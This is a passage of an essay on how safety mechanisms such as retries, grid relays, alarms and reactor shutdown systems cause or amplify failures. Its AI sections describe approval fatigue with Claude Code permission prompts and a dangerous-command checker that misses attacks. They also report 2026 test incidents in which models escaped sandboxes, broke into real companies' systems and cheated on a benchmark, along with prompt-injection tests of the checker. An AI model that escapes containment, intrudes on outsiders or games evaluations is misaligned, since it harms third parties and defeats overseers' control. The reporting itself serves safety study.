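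The study doesn't report how many outages it examined, so it shows a pattern but not how common it is. In several of these cases, D₀ is fairly clear. Without recovery, Azure would have lost some virtual machines and Facebook would have had one bad setting, but both services would have kept running. Guo and colleagues briefly consider recovery that does nothing, but reject it because it would leave every ordinary failure untreated. They suggest limiting how many repairs run at once and stopping recovery when the same failure keeps returning after a repair. They acknowledge that this requires knowledge of the whole system, and that monitoring often fails in the same outage.

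### Overloads that outlast their cause

At Facebook, repairing the original fault did not end the outage. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson and colleagues (2021) named such self-sustaining overloads metastable failures and gave them a common framework. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because similar problems have long been known in control engineering, health care and operations research.

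Systems are vulnerable to such failures when they run efficiently. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache (a fast store of recent answers) that handles 90 percent of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

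Huang and colleagues found 21 metastable failures in hundreds of public incident reports and added one from Twitter. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable failures. Engineers' mistakes and undetected bugs triggered about 45 percent of the failures studied, and retries sustained more than half. In over 55 percent, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by dropping requests. These percentages do not apply to outages in general, because companies publish reports mainly on severe outages and the researchers had to use their own judgment where reports were vague. The sustaining loop is also not always a safety mechanism, since in the Twitter case it was routine memory clean-up.

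Retries are a safety mechanism that usually works well. If one query in 100 fails at random, a program that tries up to three times fails only once in a million requests. But when queries fail because of overload, every retry adds to the load.

The effect multiplies when several layers of a system retry independently. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes a customer's request that passes through five layers of services to reach a database. If the database stops answering, the lowest layer tries three times and reports a failure. The layer above then tries again, causing three more queries. Each layer makes three attempts, so one request can cause 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 queries.

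If each query fails independently with probability f, and the layers together allow up to n attempts, a request generates (1−fⁿ)/(1−f) queries on average. This average gets close to n only when nearly every query fails.

| Share of queries that fail | Queries per request, retries at one layer (n = 3) | Queries per request, retries at five layers (n = 243) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 2 |
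| 90% | 2.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.0 | 91 |
| 100% | 3 | 243 |

At a 1 percent failure rate, the two designs put the same load on the database, so neither normal operation nor a mild test would reveal the danger.

Retries can also keep a system overloaded when new demand is within its capacity. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a server that could handle 35 requests per time step and received 30 new ones. A client retried each unanswered request every four steps. The queue cleared after a small surge in demand, but after a larger one it grew without limit, even though new requests had returned to 30 per step.

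By a rough calculation, the tipping point is 140 waiting requests. A new request then waits four steps, so its client sends a copy before the answer arrives. If every client does this, 60 messages arrive per step and the server can handle only 35. The server also spends much of its time answering copies of requests it has already served. A surge that doubles demand adds 25 requests per step to the queue, which reaches 140 in about six steps.

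Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace the underlying defect to how components interact. The retrying client and the server each respond sensibly to a problem, but each one's response disrupts the other. They argue that dropping requests, the standard remedy, treats a symptom. In their simulation, waiting longer after each failed attempt eliminated the problem. Serving new requests before retries also worked and avoided the extra delay. The simulation is deliberately simple, with clients that never give up and a queue that never fills, so it is better at showing the mechanism than at predicting how a real service would behave. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulators and service emulators to predict when a particular service becomes vulnerable.

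Amazon advises retrying at only one layer in most cases, waiting longer after each failure, and adding a random delay so that clients do not all return at once. It also limits how many retries each client can make. If a client can retry once for every ten requests, for example, retries can add at most 10 percent to the load. Amazon is more cautious about circuit breakers, which stop all calls to a service once errors pass a threshold. A circuit breaker switches the system into a different mode that is hard to test, and it can lengthen recovery.

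### Finding the loops before they happen

Ordinary fault injection seldom reveals such loops, because each step needs its own conditions. In an AWS outage on July 30, 2024, for example, management software moved data from restarting servers to other machines during a routine upgrade. Because of a bug, a few machines received a very large number of small pieces of data. Their status reports, which listed every piece, became so long that they arrived late. The software classified these machines as unhealthy and moved their data to others, whose reports became too long in turn. To reproduce the loop, a test would have needed many small pieces of data, little traffic on each, and a server that failed at the right time.

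*CSNAKE* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) presents a tool that finds the steps of a cascading failure in separate tests and joins them. It runs a system's existing tests with one injected fault at a time, which can be a delay, an error message or a wrong answer from an internal check. It then runs the same test without the fault, and treats any additional fault in the first run as a consequence of the injected one. If fault A causes B in one test and B causes A in another, the tool reports a possible loop, provided the program followed similar paths in both tests.

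In the database HBase, the tool assembled a loop from three tests:

- Slowing the assignment of data to servers caused errors in the requests that carry out the assignment.
- Injecting those errors in a cluster of three servers made a load balancer's check fail, because it needed at least three working servers.
- Forcing that check to fail made HBase repeat the assignments, which adds to the load that could have caused the original delay.

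No single test in HBase's collection met all the conditions for this loop.

Qian and colleagues found 15 previously unknown loops in HBase and four other widely used systems, many involving retries and recovery code. Developers have confirmed five and fixed two. Injecting a single fault and checking whether it led to the same fault again would have missed 11 of the 15. Two existing random-testing tools found none, although the researchers could try each on only one system.

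The tool also produces many false alarms. It reported 121 groups of loops, of which only 17 were real, including two duplicates. When the researchers allowed at most one injected delay per loop, it reported 54 groups, 16 of them real. Most of the rest were forms of overload that developers already knew about and accepted. A loop assembled from separate tests is only a prediction that the whole chain can occur, so confirmation by developers is stronger evidence than the tool's report.

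### How a relay decides to disconnect a line

Power grids have a similar problem. Protective relays disconnect lines and generators to prevent damage, but each disconnection shifts power onto the remaining equipment.

A common type, the distance relay, sits at one end of a transmission line and measures the voltage there and the current flowing into the line. It divides the voltage by the current to get the impedance. A short circuit draws a large current and pulls the voltage down, so the impedance drops. It drops further when the short circuit is closer, so the relay can use the impedance to estimate the distance to the short circuit.

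The relay has three zones. Zone 1 covers most of the relay's own line, and the relay trips at once for a short circuit there. Zone 2 reaches past the far end of the line, and zone 3 reaches across the next line. In these outer zones the relay waits before it trips, which gives relays closer to the fault time to act. Zone 3 is a backup in case a neighboring relay fails. *Computer Simulation of Cascading Disturbances in Electric Power Systems* (Thorp and Wang, 2001) usually sets zone 3 to 80 percent of the line's own impedance plus 120 percent of the next line's in its simulations of the New York grid.

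A heavy overload can look like a distant short circuit because it also raises the current and lowers the voltage. Suppose two neighboring lines each have an impedance of 37.5 ohms, so that zone 3 extends to 75 ohms, and the relay normally measures 150 ohms. If the current doubles and the voltage falls by 10 percent, the measured impedance falls to 150 × 0.9/2 = 67.5 ohms, which is inside zone 3. Real relays also use the timing between voltage and current, which differs between overloads and short circuits, so they tolerate more load than this simplified example suggests. The relay's built-in delay does little to prevent a trip, since an overload can last for minutes. When the relay trips, the power moves to other lines and brings their relays closer to tripping.

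In this case the relay works as its owner set it, but other wrong trips come from hidden failures in the relay or its settings. Barnes, Mate and Tabarez (2021), in *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid*, give the example of a stuck zone 3 timer. The relay behaves normally until a short circuit occurs on the next line, then trips without waiting, and the grid loses two lines instead of one. *Analysis of power system disturbances due to relay hidden failures*, a 1994 thesis, calls the area in which such an event would expose a particular defect that defect's region of vulnerability.

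*An Importance Sampling Application* (Bae and Thorp, 1998) describes how a blackout developed in the western United States on July 2, 1996. An electrical flashover hit a line near the Jim Bridger power plant. A protective device then wrongly disconnected a second line from the plant, which triggered an automatic emergency scheme and led two of the plant's generating units to trip.

When a line trips in Bae and Thorp's model, the relays on every line connected to its ends may wrongly trip those lines too. If there are four such lines and each has a 1 percent chance of tripping wrongly, at least one does so about 4 percent of the time. Major disturbances typically involve six or seven unlikely events. If six wrong trips in a row each had an independent 4 percent chance, the sequence would follow fewer than one in 200 million line trips. Large blackouts happen far more often than that, which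 suggests that the events are not independent. One reason is that each trip shifts load onto other lines, making another trip more likely.

### North America, August 2003

Overload and zone 3 relays both contributed to the blackout of August 14, 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Between 3:05 and 3:41 PM, three major lines in northern Ohio sagged into trees and short-circuited, and relays correctly disconnected them. Their power moved to other lines, including smaller ones that began to fail, and voltages in the area dropped.

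At 4:05:57 PM, a zone 3 relay disconnected another major line, Sammis–Star. The line had no short circuit, but its high current and low voltage put its impedance within the relay's reach. The U.S.–Canadian task force that investigated the blackout identified this trip as the start of the uncontrolled cascade. Power surged along other routes toward northern Ohio, and more relays in Ohio and Michigan disconnected lines, several because of overload rather than short circuits. Within about seven minutes, the cascade had spread to New York and Ontario and shut down more than 500 generating units.

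The relays amplified a failure that the trees and the loss of the first lines had started, but by how much is uncertain. If Sammis–Star had stayed connected, operators would have had more time to relieve it by cutting off some customers in the Cleveland area. They might not have used that time, because their alarm software had failed earlier that afternoon and they did not understand how serious the situation was. The overloaded line might also have sagged into something and short-circuited.

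Afterwards, North American grid authorities told owners of major lines to check their zone 3 settings. Each relay had to keep its line connected at 150 percent of the line's emergency current rating, even with voltage down to 85 percent of normal. At that point the measured impedance is 0.85/1.5, or 57 percent, of its value at the emergency rating and normal voltage. The rule keeps zone 3 as a backup against short circuits but gives operators some time to deal with an overload.

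### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On April 28, 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within about 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power. The main problem was high voltage. POWER magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarizes the final report of an expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

Part of the current in a grid carries reactive power, which moves back and forth to maintain electric and magnetic fields and does no useful work. A power plant that absorbs reactive power lowers the local voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. A plant that disconnected stopped absorbing it altogether.

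In the half hour before the collapse, power on the European grid had swung back and forth in two episodes. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised voltages in Spain and Portugal, leaving less margin for any further rise.

From 12:32 PM, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts and voltages began to climb. At 12:32:57, overvoltage protection tripped a transformer near Granada and cut off 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later, another 727 megawatts was lost near Badajoz, followed within two seconds by 928 megawatts in several regions. Each loss raised the voltage at the plants still connected. By 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of the European grid. Automatic schemes disconnected customers to balance the loss of generation but could not stop the collapse.

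Some of the protection acted too early. According to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026), the panel found that many renewable plants disconnected before the voltage at their grid connection reached the specified limit, and that some had overvoltage protection set below what regulations allowed. These false trips removed equipment that was holding the voltage down. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) notes that rooftop solar systems also disconnected when protection in their inverters, which convert solar power for the grid, reacted to the voltage.

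T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) stresses that the panel named no single cause, so the protection cannot be called the sole one. PV Tech counts at least 15 contributing factors. Several conventional power plants supplied less than 75 percent of the voltage support that the grid operator had requested, and operators switched important voltage-control equipment by hand, which took time. The panel could not explain some disconnections because records were missing. The trips clearly amplified the voltage rise, but nobody has established whether the grid would have survived if every plant had stayed connected up to its proper limit.

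### What the same relays prevent

Without relays, a short circuit would keep drawing current until something burned or melted, and would pull down the voltage for everyone nearby. A grid without relays would therefore also fail, and repairs would take longer because a large transformer can take many months to replace. Spain restored power everywhere within about 16 hours, which would hardly have been possible if the high voltage had destroyed equipment across the country.

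Protection also helped to contain the Iberian collapse. Two seconds after Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of the continental grid, relays disconnected the main lines to France. That left the peninsula without help from its neighbors, but the rest of continental Europe kept its power, apart from a small area of southern France.

The result of the counterfactual test therefore depends on what the relays are compared with. Compared with having no relays, the relays of 2003 and 2025 almost certainly prevented far more damage than they caused, but some of their trips did harm that better settings would have avoided. The comparison with better settings is the only one useful to an engineer, since nobody proposes to run a grid without protection.

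Designers have long preferred false trips to missed short circuits. Thorp and Wang call this a bias toward dependability that reduces the security of the whole grid. The bias is reasonable on an ordinary day, because planners design a grid to survive the loss of any single line, so a false trip does little harm. When a disturbance has already removed several lines, a false trip can do far more harm.

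As a remedy, Barnes and colleagues discuss adding a supervisory relay in series with the first, so that a line trips only if both operate. This prevents many false trips, but a failure of either relay can then leave a short circuit connected. The second relay therefore makes most sense at the few places where a false trip would do the most damage. To find such places, Thorp and Wang simulated 41,053 blackouts on a model of the New York grid. They ranked the 25 relays whose hidden failures contributed most to the expected loss of power and selected ten for replacement. The ranking depends on assumptions about failure probabilities, including that a new relay halves the risk.

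For Europe, the ENTSO-E panel recommended a review of protection settings, stricter rules on staying connected during high voltage, and automatic load-shedding schemes that adapt to conditions. Recovery from a grid collapse also depends on selected power stations starting without outside power and re-energizing the lines. Spain's competition regulator has warned that the country's restoration process has never been fully tested (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

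## Human error: setting, overriding and testing protections

The relays that disconnected lines in Ohio and power plants in Spain acted on settings that people had chosen. People also decide whether to believe an alarm, when to override an automatic system and how to test it. A mistake in any of these decisions can defeat an otherwise sound protection.

### Relay settings

Grid companies in North America have to report misoperations, in which a protection trips needlessly, trips too late or fails to trip. Sticht (2021), in *Investigation of Misoperations on the North American BPS*, analyzed the reports from 2016 to 2020 for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Incorrect settings were the leading cause:

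| Cause | Share of misoperations |
|---|---|
| Incorrect settings | 23.5% |
| Failure of the relay itself | 18.9% |
| Communication failures | 10.6% |
| Faulty voltage or current inputs | 10.2% |
| Mistakes that staff left behind after working on site | 10.1% |
| Design and logic errors | 7.7% |
| Other and unknown | 19.1% |

Needless trips made up 95.5 percent of the total. In about 3 percent of cases the protection failed to trip, and in a little over 1 percent it tripped too slowly.

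Wrong settings are mostly a problem with newer relays. An electromechanical relay has a few dials, while a microprocessor relay is a small computer that may have hundreds of settings. In Sticht's data, incorrect settings caused 37 percent of the misoperations of microprocessor relays but only 7 percent of those of electromechanical ones. Failures of the relay itself caused 17 percent of microprocessor misoperations and 37 percent of electromechanical ones. The data don't include the number of relays in service, so we can't tell from them which type misoperates more often.

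It is hard to set a protection correctly when it rarely acts. The owner of a badly set thermostat notices within a day, but a badly set relay behaves normally until a disturbance falls between the point where it acts and the point where it should act. Until then, the mistake is a hidden failure. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 relays have wrong settings, and each experiences a disturbance that exposes the mistake once in ten years on average. The company discovers about two of the mistakes in the first year, and after five years about 12 are still hidden. Companies probably discover overly sensitive relays sooner, because heavy loads and distant short circuits are more common than short circuits on a relay's own line. The small share of missed actions in the reports may therefore understate how many relays would fail to act when needed.

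A setting can also become wrong as load grows, even if nobody changes it. The blackout of November 9, 1965, began when a backup relay at a hydroelectric plant near Niagara Falls tripped a 230-kilovolt line. Engineers had set the relay in 1963 to trip at a level well below what the line could carry, and two years later the ordinary evening load reached that level. The power moved to four parallel lines, which tripped within seconds. The blackout left about 30 million people in Ontario and the northeastern United States without power.

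Incorrect settings caused 41 percent of misoperations on the western grid in 2024, according to the *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) from WECC, the region's reliability council. Misoperations from this cause rose in a year from 55, the lowest count in the five years covered, to 88, the highest. WECC suggests that companies were installing relays with unfamiliar settings while losing experienced staff. In ReliabilityFirst's region, however, relay failures caused more misoperations than incorrect settings did, 29 compared with 23, according to its *2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities*. NERC (2026), which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, is preparing its first report to focus on relay failures and incorrect settings.

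Testing a relay can also introduce mistakes, as when technicians load temporary settings and forget to restore the proper ones. WECC recorded about two such errors a year until 2024, when there were none. It recommends testing with the real settings where possible, and otherwise using an alarm that stays on while test settings are active. Wiring mistakes after site work were more common. The reports exclude needless trips that staff cause while they are still on site, so they undercount human error.

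### Alarms that staff learn to ignore

An alarm works only if someone responds to it. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The monitors sounded 187 alarms per bed per day, so a nurse looking after two patients would hear one about every four minutes. Of the 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms that the researchers checked, 89 percent were false.

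Alarms that need no action can slow people's responses to later ones. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly after hearing many such alarms in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so a busy shift might explain some of the delay. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 80 alarm-related deaths between January 2009 and June 2012. Reporting was voluntary, so the true number is probably higher.

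In industry, a single fault can set off hundreds of alarms at once. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can read and act on alarms at that rate, so the important ones were useless even though they were correct.

Staff may also turn an alarm off after false alarms. The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 people. Its chief electronics technician testified that the crew had set the general alarm not to sound automatically, because managers did not want false alarms to wake people at night. As a result, the alarm did not sound automatically in the real emergency.

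Removing unhelpful alarms works better than urging staff to pay attention. Whalen and colleagues (2014) describe a heart unit at Boston Medical Center that widened its heart-rate alarm limits and turned off most low-priority sounds. Audible alarms fell by 89 percent, from about 88,000 a week to 10,000, and the unit reported no resulting harm to patients. But a trial in one unit is too small to rule out a rare missed emergency.

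### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks with little supervision, have produced a similar problem. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

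A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Anthropic therefore used a form of fault injection to test reviewers directly. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

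An automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 percent. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker missed, so using both would have raised the share caught to 89.6 percent. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the checker's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. Adding a tired reviewer to the checker therefore catches fewer extra commands than one would expect from the reviewer's own detection rate.

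Anthropic was testing its own product and arguing for a change it had decided to make. The testers worked in a practice environment, and developers may be more careful with their own files. But the company's usage data also show people avoiding permission requests. About 62 percent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or turned off future prompts about system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

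People do scrutinize some decisions. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3 percent of its individual permission requests. Plans may simply be easier to dislike than commands, but they also come up less often and are easier to judge. This favors asking people about a few consequential decisions and leaving routine ones to software.

An earlier version of the checking software missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions that Claude attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 10 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

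### Three Mile Island

At about 4 AM on March 28, 1979, at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, the pumps stopped feeding water to a reactor's steam generators. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape. A light on the control panel went out because the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

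About two minutes later, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor. Within three minutes, the operators had shut off one pump and cut the flow from the other to a trickle.

They did this because they misjudged the water level. No instrument measured the water in the reactor itself, so operators inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that normally holds some steam to regulate pressure. As water boiled in the reactor, the steam pushed more water into the pressurizer, so the level there rose even as the total amount of water fell. The operators' training had stressed that they must never let the pressurizer fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure, and the emergency pumps appeared to be filling it.

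More than 100 alarms sounded in the first minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. They did not stop the leak until 6:22 AM, when someone closed a second valve behind the stuck one. About half of the reactor's core melted, but little radioactivity escaped the building.

The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that it would have been a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The emergency pumps had responded correctly, but the operators overrode them. The relief valve, in contrast, was a safety mechanism that itself malfunctioned, sticking open and turning a routine shutdown into a loss of coolant. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission later had plants of this design change their settings so that the reactor would shut down before the pressure was high enough to open the valve.

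The commission blamed the operators, their training and their equipment. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, and operators there had also cut the emergency cooling. That reactor was at low power, and the crew found the leak after about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could damage a core, but the company did not pass the warning to its customers before the accident.

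Operators sometimes need to stop the emergency cooling, for example after a false trip, so the regulator did not prevent them from overriding it. It required them to leave the pumps running until temperatures showed that the water was well below its boiling point, which is a more reliable sign of adequate cooling than the pressurizer level.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such situations are so difficult. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate. The operator then has to watch a system that nearly always works and take over when it fails.

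Bainbridge argued that automation makes it harder for operators to monitor a system and to take over from it. People cannot watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour without their attention lapsing, so designers add alarms, but someone then has to notice if the alarms stop working. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice and a sense of what the system has been doing. Someone running a system manually already has that sense, but a supervisor has to build it up quickly. Automatic controls can make this harder by compensating for a growing fault until they reach their limits, so the operator first learns of the fault when it is severe.

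She also pointed out that the first operators of automated plants had learned their skills by running the plants manually, but their successors would not have that experience. Operators of the most reliable systems, who have to intervene least often, may therefore need the most training. She recommended regular manual practice or simulators, but warned that a simulator can reproduce only faults that someone has thought of.

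Later experiments support part of this argument. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they reported little recent practice. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognizing a failed instrument. These pilots' greatest loss was in the skills needed to understand a failure, which the operators at Three Mile Island also lacked.

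Skills may decline quickly in some work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centers in Poland where doctors had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centers introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomized, and other changes, such as a heavier workload, could explain some of the drop.

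Claude Code's automatic checker creates a version of Bainbridge's problem. After it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. Users who have seen few requests may be more alert than the testers who had seen 50. But they have not followed the agent's work, and they take over after it has repeatedly attempted actions the checker classified as dangerous.

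### Chernobyl

The accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, began during a test of a safety mechanism. If the plant lost outside power, its emergency generators would need up to about a minute to start and power the cooling pumps. Engineers wanted to know whether the turbine, still spinning after its steam supply stopped, could run some of the pumps in the meantime. Earlier attempts had failed.

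Staff planned to run the test on April 25, 1986, during a scheduled shutdown, but the grid controller in Kiev asked them to keep supplying electricity for several more hours. The night shift therefore carried out a test it had not prepared for. The reactor's power fell far below the planned level of 700 to 1,000 megawatts. Even after withdrawing nearly all the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction, the operators could raise it only to 200 megawatts. They also disabled a signal that would have shut down the reactor when the turbine stopped, so that they could repeat the test if necessary.

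The test began at 1:23:04 AM on April 26. Thirty-six seconds later, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sent all the rods back into the core. Each rod had a section of graphite below its absorbing part. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with water beneath it. As the rod moved down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction in that region sped up before the absorbing part arrived. The rods needed about 18 seconds to go all the way in, but the reactor exploded within about ten.

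The effect was small if enough rods were already partly inserted, and the plant's rules required a minimum number. According to the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group's *INSAG-7* (1992), nobody had told the operators that the shutdown system needed this rule to work safely. The group had largely blamed the operators in 1986, but the 1992 report gave much more weight to the design.

The reactor might have been destroyed even without the shutdown, so D₀, the damage without the mechanism, may not have been zero. The pumps were slowing as the turbine lost speed, so more water was turning to steam, which increases the reaction in this type of reactor. *INSAG-7* does not settle what started the power surge, but calls the insertion of the rods a probable decisive factor.

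In 1983, startup tests on a reactor of Chernobyl's type at Ignalina, in Lithuania, showed that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reaction. The designers told other plants and proposed changes, but Chernobyl still had the original rods in 1986. The plan for the 1986 test did not consider the effect either, because the planners treated the test as an electrical matter and did not have reactor safety specialists review the plan properly. After the accident, engineers changed the rods and made them move faster, and plants had to keep more of them in the core.

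### Security tests of AI models in 2026

Before releasing a new AI model, developers test how well it can break into computer systems so that they can design suitable safeguards. The model usually runs in a sandbox, a closed environment with fictional targets, and without the released product's filters. In 2026, several companies disclosed that models had entered the systems of real organizations during such tests.

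Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that, beginning in April, three Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and the model obtained a security company's credentials. In the third, a model broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

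Meta followed in early August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing company, for giving Meta's model internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta gave NPR (2026) no further details of the damage.

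Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google saw no need to disclose the intrusions publicly because they had not harmed the companies. Google also said that the model had stopped on its own each time it identified the systems as real. Google therefore did not regard the incidents as misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

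Irregular had also built the tests in which the Claude breaches occurred, and it told The Business Times that the breaches in its tests were all part of the same issue (*Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*). This was a common-cause failure because one testing company's mistake affected multiple developers. Irregular says it has fixed all the known problems.

The open internet connection was a hidden failure, harmless until a model looked beyond its intended target. Anthropic made the situation worse by telling the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic believed this, but it was untrue because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. A model that came across a real company therefore had a reason to treat it as part of the exercise.

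Anthropic found the intrusions in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. Someone reading 1,000 random transcripts would have had only a 4 percent chance of seeing one. Even the full automated search missed a fourth incident. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic found it later, then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more. Testing the sandbox's connections directly would have been far easier, and Anthropic lists this among the checks that could have prevented the incidents. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found no evidence of such intrusions in an initial scan of its own tests.

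Some incidents of this kind happened without a misconfigured sandbox. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a properly isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), they were trying to cheat on a security benchmark. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that a Claude model took unauthorized actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

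The tests themselves caused the damage in these cases. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behavior. Testers switch these safeguards off to measure what the model can do, so the sandbox is the main remaining barrier. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations unacceptable when so much is at stake and urged federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure.

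The three Claude models in the July report behaved differently when their runs went wrong. The oldest continued its attack after recognizing that the systems were real. A newer one suspected that it was on the real internet but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns that three uncontrolled incidents are not enough to show that newer models behave better.

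Planned tests have produced firmer results without harming outsiders. Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, tried to hijack coding agents by hiding instructions in the material they read. None of 720 attempts against three recent Claude models succeeded with the automatic checker on, but only about one attempt in 1,100 succeeded with it off, so the test could show little about what the checker added.

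Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested the checker by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks the checker had missed. Anthropic improved the checker, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the share missed fell from 12 to 7 percent.

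## How often protection is the cause: the outage records

Chernobyl, the AT&T collapse and the Cloudflare outages are well documented because they were spectacular, so a collection of such cases can't show how often protection causes failures. Estimating that requires a record of every outage of a defined kind, whatever its cause. Telephone companies, computer makers and grid operators have kept such records for decades, but they chose their categories for other purposes, and almost none of the records has one for harm done by a safety mechanism. Any estimate therefore has to start from a related category, such as "recovery" or "misoperation".

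### Telephone exchanges

Toy attributes 35 percent of the processor downtime in Bell's exchanges to deficient recovery, about 30 percent to mistakes by staff, 20 percent to hardware and 15 percent to software. Recovery was deficient if the exchange failed to detect a fault, or could not isolate the faulty part and assemble a working system from the others. Before Bell had much field data, its engineers usually attributed an exchange's downtime to broken hardware.

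These are shares of a very small amount of downtime. AT&T expected a switch to be down for no more than two hours in 40 years, or three minutes a year, according to Kuhn's *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network* (1997). Bell's designers allotted two thirds of an exchange's downtime to the processor. An exchange that just met both targets would be down for two minutes a year because of its processor, including 42 seconds because of deficient recovery.

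Kuhn's data cover the US public telephone network from April 1992 to March 1994. Companies had to tell the Federal Communications Commission about outages affecting more than 30,000 customers, and Kuhn sorted about 300 of these reports by cause. He measured damage in customer-minutes, the number of customers served by the failed equipment multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes.

| Cause | Outages | Average length (minutes) | Share of customer-minutes |
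|---|---|---|---|
| Overloads | 18 | 1,124 | 44% |
| Acts of nature | 32 | 828 | 18% |
| Mistakes by outsiders, mostly cut cables | 73 | 360 | 14% |
| Mistakes by company staff | 77 | 149 | 14% |
| Hardware | 56 | 160 | 7% |
| Software, in recovery mode | 31 | 87 | 1.5% |
| Software, in normal operation | 13 | 188 | 0.6% |
| Vandalism | 3 | 456 | 0.6% |

Of the 44 software failures, 31 happened in recovery mode. About half the software in a telephone switch detects and corrects errors, so if every line were equally likely to cause an outage, one would expect about 22. Recovery code runs for only a small part of the time, so a minute of recovery was far riskier than a minute of normal operation.

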